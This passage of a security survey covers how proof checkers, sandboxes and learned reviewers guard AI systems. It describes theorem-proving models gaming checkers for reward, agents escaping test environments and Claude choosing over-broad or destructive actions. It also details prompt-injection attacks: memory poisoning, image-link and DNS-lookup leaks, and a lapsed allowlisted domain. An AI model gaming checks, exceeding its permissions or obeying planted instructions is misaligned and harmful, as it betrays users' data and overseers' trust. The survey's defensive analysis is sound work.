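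The kernel's security now depends on that checker, which has about 5,000 lines. Cai and colleagues found 13 bugs in it while preparing to verify it. Some of its algebraic rules were false. For some kinds of step, it accepted whatever conclusion the certificate supplied without checking it. Other bugs let it read or write outside its own memory. Because the checker didn't always check, Cai and colleagues were able to forge certificates that would get unsafe programs past the kernel's safety checks, without breaking the mathematics of certificate checking.

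Their replacement, Keel, has machine-checked proofs that it accepts only valid certificates, makes no memory errors and runs in time proportional to the size of its input. It accepted all the genuine certificates in a set of 1,891 that BCF's checker accepted, and 16 valid ones that BCF's checker had rejected, and it rejected the forgeries. It was also 1.3 times faster. Cai and colleagues still trust the compiler, the program that prints Keel as C code, the part of the verifier that specifies what a certificate must prove, and their own descriptions of arithmetic, the C language and the kernel's functions.

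Even with proofs, someone must decide what "safe" means. In *Proof-Carrying Verification for eBPF*, Fink (2026) proposes moving the search for proofs out of the kernel and leaving only a small checker inside. Fink calls the shared safety policy a central design problem, since it must cover every kernel function that a program can call and be updated whenever those functions change.

### Soundness bugs in Lean

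Cai and colleagues wrote Keel's proofs in Lean, a language for mathematics and verified software, so confidence in Keel also depends on Lean. Lean's core proof checker must never accept a proof of a false statement. Anything follows from a contradiction, so one such flaw is enough to "prove" any statement, including that an unsafe program is safe.

In the summer of 2026, people working with AI found several of these flaws in quick succession.

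| Release with the fix | Flaw | Found with | Would another check have caught it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 July | Some definitions could contain undefined variables | GPT-5.6 Sol | Yes, the recommended checking tool |
| 28 July | One argument in certain nested definitions went unchecked | An AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture | Only an up-to-date independent checker |
| 21 August | Whether two expressions counted as equal could depend on earlier questions | OpenAI's internal models | Yes, an independent checker |
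| 21 August | Lean skipped a safeguard when it couldn't classify an expression | OpenAI's internal models | The main independent checker had the same flaw |
| 21 August | A counter overflowed and corrupted memory | OpenAI's internal models | Yes, checkers that don't run on Lean's own software |

The first flaw did little to help attackers because it required malicious code in the same process as the core program, and such code could already cheat in easier ways, according to The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026). Lean's developers recommend a tool called comparator for checking proofs that may be dishonest, and this flaw didn't affect it. The flaw of 28 July could also be used to get past comparator, according to the reference's notes on *Lean 4.32.2* (2026). The developers then reviewed the surrounding code, and the notes on *Lean 4.33.0* (2026) list another soundness bug that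 affected comparator's users.

The flaw of 28 July came to light when Ramana Kumar published a supposed disproof of the Collatz conjecture, made with AI assistance, to expose it. The conjecture says that repeatedly halving even numbers, and tripling odd ones and adding 1, always leads to 1. skybrian quotes the developers' account in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. The proof also passed a week-old version of nanoda, an independent checker written in another programming language. Nanoda checked the argument that Lean ignored, but it had an unrelated bug, and the proof used exactly the expression that nanoda would wrongly accept as that argument. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the model had seen the report of nanoda's bug.

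Using two checkers still made the attack harder, because it needed two bugs. But Littlewood and Rushby's warning about multiplying failure rates applies even more strongly when someone can search for an input on which both checkers fail. The checkers also aren't fully independent. A third one, lean4lean, had the July flaw because its developers had copied that part of the design from Lean. According to the notes on *Lean 4.33.1* (2026), nanoda accepted one of the false proofs found with OpenAI's models.

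The August flaw about equality shows how subtle these errors can be. Lean's equality test sometimes returns "no" for two expressions that are equal, which is harmless by itself. To save time, Lean stored the pairs it had found equal and combined them, so that if a equals b and b equals c, it would also report that a equals c. A direct test of a and c might still have returned "no". An attacker could therefore get different answers at different times, use them to build a definition with inconsistent parts, and derive a contradiction. The fix was to store each answer separately.

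These flaws do not cast doubt on ordinary mathematics in Lean. According to the notes on *Lean 4.34.0* (2026), the three August flaws need deliberately constructed input and matter only for proofs from an untrusted source. An adviser that supplies certificates is an untrusted source. The developers fixed the July flaw within hours of the report, but an operator is protected only after installing the update.

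### Proofs that exploit the software around the checker

An AI system can exploit a checker without an attacker's help. Developers often train a model to write proofs by rewarding it whenever the proof-checking software reports success, which also rewards any trick that produces a false report. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) found that at least three proofs claimed for the model DeepSeek-Prover-V2 depended on a bug in an older version of Lean. The bug let a command that searches for useful theorems report success even though no complete proof had reached the core program.

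*Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (2026) describes a similar case with a smaller version of the same model. The model's proof by induction had a base case and an inductive step, and it compiled. The test software searched the text for "sorry", Lean's placeholder for a missing proof, and found none. But when the researchers had Lean list the proof's assumptions, the placeholder was among them. Lean had tried several commands in the inductive step, and the last one left the step unproved. Training alone can favour such proofs, even if the model does not mean to deceive.

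The list of assumptions also shows when a proof uses a different shortcut. Lean can settle a question by compiling and running a program, which is fast but adds the compiler to the trusted part. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug that the security firm found while using GPT-5.6 to review code. The bug affected a Lean function that cuts a piece out of a text. For a piece at an enormously distant position, the function's mathematical definition gives an empty text, but the compiled version returned the whole text. Trail of Bits used this conflict to prove that an empty text was not empty, and from that derived a very short "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem. The bug was not in Lean's core program, and the list of assumptions shows that the proof relies on the compiler.

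Errors can come from still lower levels. According to the notes on Lean 4.33.1, older versions of GMP, a widely used library for arithmetic with large numbers, could make Lean accept incorrect results, and some official releases had contained such a version. kirancodes.me's *who watches the watchers* examines lean-zip, a program that handles compressed files and has proofs of correctness. A 156-byte file with an absurd declared size made Lean's runtime software, which the proofs did not cover, write past the end of a 23-byte block of memory.

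### Software that comes with the adviser

A learned adviser brings a lot of other software with it, and an attacker may be able to exploit a flaw in that software without influencing any recommendation. For example, developers long stored many models in Python's "pickle" format, which can include instructions that run when a program loads the file. Someone who loads a downloaded model in this format may run a stranger's code before the model makes any prediction. Formats such as safetensors avoid this by storing only numbers and descriptions of them, although the program that reads the file can still have bugs.

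The model usually runs inside an inference server, which accepts requests over a network, and relies on machine-learning libraries and a graphics driver. The hospital can put all of this in an isolated process that receives a request, returns one of the permitted answers and can't open any other connection. This isolation protects against some flaws better than others.

| Flaw | Does isolating the adviser contain the harm? |
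|---|---|
| A model file runs hidden code | Mostly; the code can reach only what the isolated process can reach |
| A machine-learning library corrupts memory | Mostly, for the same reason |
| An inference server gives one user's data to another | No; the server needs both users' data to do its job |
| A graphics driver lets a program take over the machine | Often not; part of the driver runs in the kernel, which enforces the isolation |
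| A checker accepts a forged certificate | No; the system then treats the action as authorised |
| A hard-deny clause refuses legitimate requests | No; the gatekeeper enforces the clause outside the isolated process |

If the adviser is isolated, an attacker who exploits either of the first two flaws can control only its answers. The gatekeeper's proof already covers malicious answers, but the attacker's code can still leak the records it reads by encoding them in its choice among permitted answers.

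Isolation has to be sound as well. Moon and Varshney point out that engineers test and review the usual isolation software but don't formally verify it. They cite Copy Fail, a recently disclosed Linux kernel flaw that let attackers gain greater privileges and went unnoticed for nearly ten years.

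## Reports from deployed systems and incidents

Operators have run learned advisers behind fixed checks for about ten years. Their reports describe real use, but the operators choose what to publish.

### From advice to control in a data centre

In 2016, DeepMind and Google built an adviser that recommended settings for the cooling equipment in Google's data centres. Staff vetted each recommendation and carried it out themselves. They learned some new practices this way, such as spreading the cooling load over more equipment, but found that the recommendations took too much effort and supervision to carry out. As Gamble and Gao (2018) describe in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, Google then let the system control the cooling directly. It repeats the same cycle every five minutes:

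1. Software in the cloud collects readings from thousands of sensors.
2. Neural networks predict how different combinations of actions would affect energy use.
3. The software rules out actions that it has little confidence in or that break safety constraints written by the staff. It then picks the ones that should use the least energy.
4. The data centre's own control system checks the chosen actions against a separate set of constraints before carrying them out.

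If the AI breaks a constraint, the system switches automatically to a neutral state. Staff can also return to the industry's usual fixed rules at any time. The design therefore has a gatekeeper, a monitor and a fallback, and the local check does some of the work staff used to do. An attacker who took over the cloud software could waste electricity, but could overheat the servers only if the local constraints or the sensor readings were wrong.

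Energy savings, relative to performance before AI control, grew from 12% to about 30% over nine months. Gamble and Gao kept the system within a narrower range than it could have used, giving up some savings for safety. The savings measure the adviser's value, but Gamble and Gao don't report how often the local check rejected an action, so it's unclear how much the data centre needed the gatekeeper.

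### Sandboxes and learned reviewers in coding agents

Coding agents have also moved from human approval to automatic checks, but part of the new checker is learned. OpenAI's agent, Codex, normally works in a sandbox, where it can read files, edit only certain folders and run local commands without network access. It used to ask the user before doing anything else. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes an option in which a second agent answers these requests after considering what the user wanted, the security policy and the likely effects. OpenAI's documentation calls this "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", because the limits of the sandbox stay the same.

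Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect of combining a sandbox with a reviewer, using 10,000 Codex actions from OpenAI's internal use. The sandbox contained 9,280 of the actions, and the reviewer approved 713 of the other 720. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the seven refusals, and stopped to ask the user after the other three. Manual approval would have interrupted users 720 times instead of three. Most of the reduction in risk may come from the sandbox, which covered 93% of the actions and doesn't depend on a model's judgement.

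In Claude Code's "auto mode", described in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the agent can read and search files without a check. It can also edit files inside the project without one, because users can review those edits through version control. A classifier judges nearly all other actions, including shell commands. It reads the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the text that its tools return. Instructions planted in that text therefore can't reach the classifier directly, and the agent can't use explanations to persuade it. But the classifier also can't tell whether the agent looked up a value, such as a job number, or made it up.

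The developers published these error rates in March and April 2026:

| Checker | Cases | Dangerous actions missed | Other actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | 17% | – |
| Claude Code | 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | 5.7% | – |
| Claude Code | 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's staff | – | 0.4% |
| Codex | Synthetic actions that went beyond what the user wanted | 9.7% | – |
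| Codex | Synthetic prompt injections that run code or steal data | 0.7% | – |
| Codex | Real requests to leave the sandbox | – | 0.9%, some perhaps rightly |

The 17% miss rate comes from only about nine misses, so the true rate for such actions could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed change to the code) hasn't agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history. Claude Code's classifier works in two stages. The first, which is quick and cautious, missed only 6.6% of these actions but also blocked 8.5% of ordinary ones, so Anthropic added a slower stage that rechecks whatever the first one flags.

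An outside test found a much higher miss rate than Anthropic's. According to besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, the testers wrote 128 scenarios that varied things like how much an action could affect and how risky its setting was. Auto mode missed 115 of 142 actions that exceeded the agent's authority, or 81%, and blocked 22 of 111 that didn't. Some of the misses were actions that auto mode never sends to the classifier. Among the actions it does send, the miss rate was still 70%. Anthropic's cases came from real sessions, so both results can be correct. An operator shouldn't apply either rate to work that doesn't resemble the cases it came from.

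Anthropic later commissioned Trajectory Labs to try 72 prompt injections ten times each on several models. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models with permission checks turned off, so the test is weak evidence of how much auto mode helps. It gives better evidence about Codex, where the reviewer cut the success rate against GPT-5.6 Sol from 19.03% to 5.83%. Trajectory Labs had optimised the attacks against an older Claude model and not against either reviewer, so attacks adapted to the reviewers might succeed more often. OpenAI has since released a new version of its reviewer.

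These rates don't apply when users bypass the checker, as many do. In June 2026, 5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had a rule that allowed any shell command. Another 43% had rules that allowed any program in a language such as Python, which gives the agent almost the same freedom. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks turned off. Auto mode now ignores such broad rules while it is on, but narrower rules still let commands skip the classifier.

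Neither developer presents its reviewer as a guarantee. Trębacz and colleagues report that attackers in internal tests misled Codex's reviewer into approving commands. They add that the reviewer can't see what happens inside the sandbox and may approve a harmless-looking request from a model that hides its intentions. Anthropic has added "hard denies", which are actions its classifier should never approve, such as sending secrets outside the organisation. Despite the name, these lack the proof behind the hard-deny set, because a model still decides whether a command is one of those actions.

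### Eleven attacks and the principles they broke

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* analyses eleven attacks on AI products in terms of five principles: least privilege, protecting the trusted part from tampering, complete mediation, secure information flow and allowing for human error. All eleven attacks violated secure information flow. The table lists the other principles the paper links to each attack in its summary or fuller descriptions, which differ slightly.

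| Product or attack | What happened | Other principles broken |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 Copilot | A message led the assistant to hide private data in a link, which the user then clicked | Least privilege; complete mediation |
| Devin, exposed ports | A web page led the coding agent to put its whole file system on the internet | Least privilege |
| Devin, leaked secrets | Planted text led the agent to send out passwords with its ordinary tools | Least privilege |
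| ChatGPT's memory | A document or web page planted lasting instructions | Tamper resistance; least privilege |
| Amp | Planted text led the coding agent to change its own security settings | Tamper resistance |
| DeepSeek | An uploaded file made the user's browser run code that stole a login token | Complete mediation |
| Terminal DiLLMa | A model's output contained hidden codes that controlled the user's terminal | Complete mediation |
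| ChatGPT Operator | A software issue led the agent to copy personal data into an attacker's page | Human error |
| Cursor | A ticket led the code editor to leak passwords and keys | Least privilege; complete mediation; tamper resistance |
| Claude Code | A code file led the agent to leak secrets through a permitted command | Least privilege |
| AI ClickFix | A web page led an agent to paste a malicious command into a terminal | Least privilege; human error |

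The table shows how such products can fail but not which failures are most common. The security researcher Johann Rehberger reported ten of the eleven attacks. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, which Rehberger wrote with Christodorescu and colleagues, first collected them. A researcher with other interests might have found a different mix.

### ChatGPT's poisoned memory

ChatGPT can store facts about a user and bring them into later conversations. The attack on its Mac app used this feature to turn one malicious document or web page into lasting surveillance:

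1. The user asked ChatGPT to read a document or page that contained a planted instruction.
2. ChatGPT saved the instruction in its memory.
3. In every later conversation, the instruction told ChatGPT to add an invisible image to its replies. The image's web address pointed to the attacker's server and contained the user's words.
4. The app tried to load the image, and in doing so sent those words to the attacker.

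The planted text became dangerous when it entered the memory, because ChatGPT then treated it as the user's own wishes, even after the user closed the document. A gatekeeper could have refused to save anything from an outside source, but this would also have blocked legitimate requests to remember something from a web page. A second check could have stopped the app from requesting the image, since it had no need to contact arbitrary servers.

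Some developers now prevent their agents from automatically opening a web address unless it is already publicly indexed, according to *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a guide from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. An address that contains somebody's private conversation would normally fail this check.

### Claude Code's leak through a permitted command

Claude Code required user approval for many shell commands that could send data to unknown places, but it let the agent run "ping" without approval. Ping tests whether another computer responds, and seems harmless because it sends no files.

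An attacker could use an instruction hidden in a code file to tell the agent to read the project's secret keys and then ping a domain name containing one of them. If the key were "k7x2", the name might be k7x2.attacker.example. Before a computer can ping a name, it has to look up its numerical address. The lookup goes to the server responsible for that name, which the attacker runs, so the attacker receives the key even if the ping fails.

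The permission rule checked the command's name but not its arguments. A better rule might have allowed ping only for a few known addresses. Blocking all network access from the sandbox, including name lookups, would have covered ping and any other command that looks up a name. ActPlane's data labelling would also suit this case, because it could let the agent ping freely until a process had read the keys and block pings after that.

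### ForcedLeak and the expired domain

Salesforce's Agentforce lets companies run AI agents on their customer records. Many of these companies use a web form to collect details from possible customers, known as leads. In September 2025 the security firm Noma disclosed ForcedLeak, an attack that began with such a form. Noma's researchers put a list of questions and instructions in the form's description field. The text stayed in the company's records until an employee asked the agent about that lead.

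The agent then followed the planted text along with the employee's request. Willison quotes the text in *ForcedLeak*. It contained questions about how many leads there were, what colour red and yellow make, and what the leads' email addresses were, followed by an instruction to end the answer with an image whose web address contained those email addresses. Loading the image would send the addresses to whoever ran the server.

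Salesforce's defence against this was to let its pages load images only from an approved list of sites. However, one domain on the list had expired, and Noma's researchers registered it for about five dollars, as O'Reilly recounts. The software then allowed an image from that domain because it was still on the list.

In statements quoted by The Hacker News (2025), Noma said the leak happened partly because the model couldn't distinguish legitimate data from malicious instructions, and Salesforce said it had taken back the domain and now stops its agents from sending output to any address that isn't on a trusted list.

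The repair closes a gap in enforcement, but it still relies on a list of domain names, which is safe only while the right people own them. The trusted part therefore includes the domain registrations and whoever has to renew them. The lapsed domain's entry was presumably correct when added. Complete checks like those of Jalil Sarghaleh and Hazrati wouldn't have found the error, because nothing in the list or the software changed when the registration lapsed. An operator has to keep checking who owns each domain, or remove the ones it no longer uses.

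A month earlier, Salesforce had begun requiring human confirmation for more of its agents' actions, such as resetting a password or cancelling an order, according to its *Security Advisories*. The change wouldn't have stopped ForcedLeak, because loading an image was not one of those actions.

Services inside an isolation boundary can also give agents a way out. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* reports that in 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped their isolated test environments through shared infrastructure and compromised systems at OpenAI and Hugging Face.

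### Tickets and issues as a way into software projects

Many software projects let anyone open an "issue" to report a fault, and companies often turn customers' complaints into tickets. An assistant that reads these reports takes in text from people who have no permission to change the project, though the assistant itself may have that permission.

In the attack on Cursor, an AI code editor, the attacker planted text in a ticket in the tracking system Jira. When a developer had Cursor work on the ticket, the text led it to search the project or the rest of the developer's computer for secrets, such as credentials for Amazon's cloud service, and send them to the attacker. Small changes in wording got past the model's own safeguards. The attack worked only if the developer had turned off approval for Cursor's connection to Jira, or for its actions in general. An attacker with stolen credentials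 may be able to change the project directly, without the assistant.

The attack on ChatGPT Operator, an agent that works through a web browser, began with an issue on the code-hosting site GitHub. The user asked the agent to investigate the issue, and a link in it led the agent to the attacker's page. The page contained instructions to visit another site where the user was logged in, copy personal details from that site's settings page and paste them into a text box on the attacker's page. The attacker's page captured the details as soon as they were pasted, so a confirmation prompt before submitting a form would have come too late.

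In both cases a person started the agent. If a project runs an assistant on every new issue, a stranger can start the assistant by opening an issue. It is probably safest to give that assistant no secrets and let it choose only from a fixed list of labels, such as "bug" or "duplicate". An attacker could then get an issue mislabelled but not much else. An assistant that reviews proposed code changes needs similar limits, because a stranger may have written the code it reads. If it can also approve changes, or run the project's build software with access to the project's keys, it is part of the trusted computing base.

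### The hijacked AI tool in the Binance theft

On 29 October 2026, thieves stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The FBI and the US Secret Service blame a North Korean group called TraderTraitor (Greig, 2026, *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft*). North Korea denies it.

Constantin (2026), in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*, summarises the exchange's own incident report:

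1. In June, an engineer on the team responsible for Binance's wallets downloaded a developer tool that the attackers had tampered with. Binance replaced the computer and reset the engineer's credentials, but the attackers had already learned who the engineer's colleagues were.
2. In September, somebody posing as a project director contacted another engineer, who was looking for a job. After several interviews, the engineer downloaded a coding test that contained malware.
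3. On 20 October, the attackers used this engineer's computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to gain control of the systems of two wallet developers.
4. Nine days later, they used stolen credentials to run a malicious script against the service that authorises payments from the wallets. In four minutes they emptied five wallets of 233 million units of the currency XRP, and then moved on to others, including bitcoin.

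Commentators disagree about how much AI contributed to the Binance hack. Landymore (2026) blames Binance's employees in the headline *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened Because Its Employees Were Vibe Coding*, where "vibe coding" means letting an AI write software with little review. Binance's founder, Changpeng Zhao, emphasised how AI helps attackers, saying it makes hacking "so much easier", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Binance's $6.3 Billion Hack* (2026). In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, the security executive Ori Segal argues that the only new element was Binance's own AI tool and that the other steps needed no AI.

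Segal's view fits Binance's account best. Tampered downloads, fake recruiters and stolen credentials are all older than AI agents, and the tool helped with only one step. EconoTimes' *Binance Traces $6.34 Billion Theft to Months-Long Intrusion Campaign* (2026) likewise describes the internal tools as a way to reach wallet engineers' devices. The theft still required credentials that the payment service accepted.

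Whether the tool made the theft possible depends on whether the attackers could have reached those two developers without it. They had already spent months on the operation and controlled a colleague's computer, so they might well have found another way, perhaps more slowly. Either way, a tool that can give somebody control of a wallet developer's system belongs in the trusted computing base for the wallets. If the attackers gave the tool orders as the engineer, they didn't need to fool the model. In that case, narrower permissions for the tool would have helped, but training the model to resist prompt injection would not.

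### What incident reports leave out

Incident reports show that an attack succeeded, but not how many attempts failed or how many similar systems were not compromised. Eleven successful attacks would be alarming among a hundred deployed agents, but among millions they might mean that the average agent is fairly safe. Incident reports also don't show whether gatekeepers work, because operators rarely announce what a gatekeeper has stopped.

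Anthropic has described three actions that its classifier blocked inside the company. In one, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public site. In another, it tried to stop processes across about 2,000 groups of running software and queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of graphics processors. In the third, somebody asked for read-only access to billing, and Claude chose a role with full administrative control. These examples show that the classifier has prevented some real harm, but Anthropic chose them, and a similar list of harmful actions the classifier missed would have been just as useful.

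Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that about 10% of one customer's session transcripts included a denial, and treats this as evidence that the classifier is useful. But false blocks alone could produce that figure. At Anthropic's measured false-block rate of 0.4%, a session with 26 harmless actions has about a 10% chance of at least one false block. Someone would have to examine a sample of the denials to find out how many were justified.

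Anthropic's best field comparison of manual approval and auto mode uses sessions that its safety systems flagged in May and June 2026. A model classified 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval as containing serious harm that the user hadn't asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with auto mode. These are shares of flagged sessions, not all sessions. Users also chose their own mode, so those who approved actions by hand may have been doing riskier work.

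Some successful attacks are never recorded as incidents because nobody notices them. When an attack leaks data through an invisible image or a name lookup, the victim sees nothing unusual. O'Reilly warns that this gives organisations false confidence, because each day without a visible problem makes the next risky connection feel safer. A company with no known incidents may have good defences, no attackers or poor logs. OpenAI keeps records of Codex's requests, approvals and blocked connections, and an AI agent reads them to help its security team investigate alerts. Such records make undetected attacks less likely, but an attacker could plant explanations in them to mislead the agent, as has happened with other log-reading assistants.

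### Current guidance compared with the incidents

Guidance from 2025 and 2026 mostly agrees with the lessons of these incidents. The Frontier Model Forum's guide, published in June 2026, recommends fixed controls outside the agent's reasoning, such as sandboxes and limits on tools and network connections. It treats classifiers as a useful addition and advises against relying on detection alone. For the surrounding infrastructure, it refers readers to established official standards, including the Cybersecurity Framework of the US standards agency NIST.

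The guide also recommends checking an agent for the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate with the outside world. An agent with all three is especially dangerous, so one proposed remedy is never to combine them. ForcedLeak and the leak from Claude Code needed all three, but the attack on Amp didn't. In that attack, the planted text led the agent to permit new commands in its own settings, which could damage the user's computer even if it held nothing private. To prevent that, the operator has to keep the settings where the agent can't change them.

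For the third part of the trifecta, the guide suggests letting an email agent write only to approved recipients. ForcedLeak shows that a list of approved destinations needs maintenance, because a destination can change hands after approval. The guide says the security of such controls depends on how carefully people implement them, but it doesn't discuss this problem.

The sharpest disagreement is over whether a second model should check the first. OpenAI and Anthropic both use a model as the reviewer. O'Reilly's article says ordinary code must check each action, because a second model can be fooled in the same way as the first. In its example, an agent tries to pay a $1.2 million invoice and the gatekeeper refuses because the limit is $50,000, whatever the agent has read. This rule works well for payments, which have an amount and a recipient, but not for a shell command whose danger depends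 on what the user meant. The article accepts that some decisions have no structure that code can check. For those, it recommends keeping the model, making its actions reversible and requiring human review above a threshold.

Advice on human review has become more cautious. In August 2025, Salesforce told customers to require confirmation before any sensitive action by their agents. The Frontier Model Forum still recommends confirmation for high-stakes or irreversible actions, but it warns that prompts people click through may create an illusion of oversight. It also suggests granting a permission only for the task that needs it and withdrawing it immediately afterwards. This would have limited what a hijacked tool could do at Binance, if wallet developers' systems were outside its current task. The Forum's guide lists the idea as an open research question, partly because many people want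 agents for recurring jobs, such as updating a calendar every day, which need the same permissions repeatedly.
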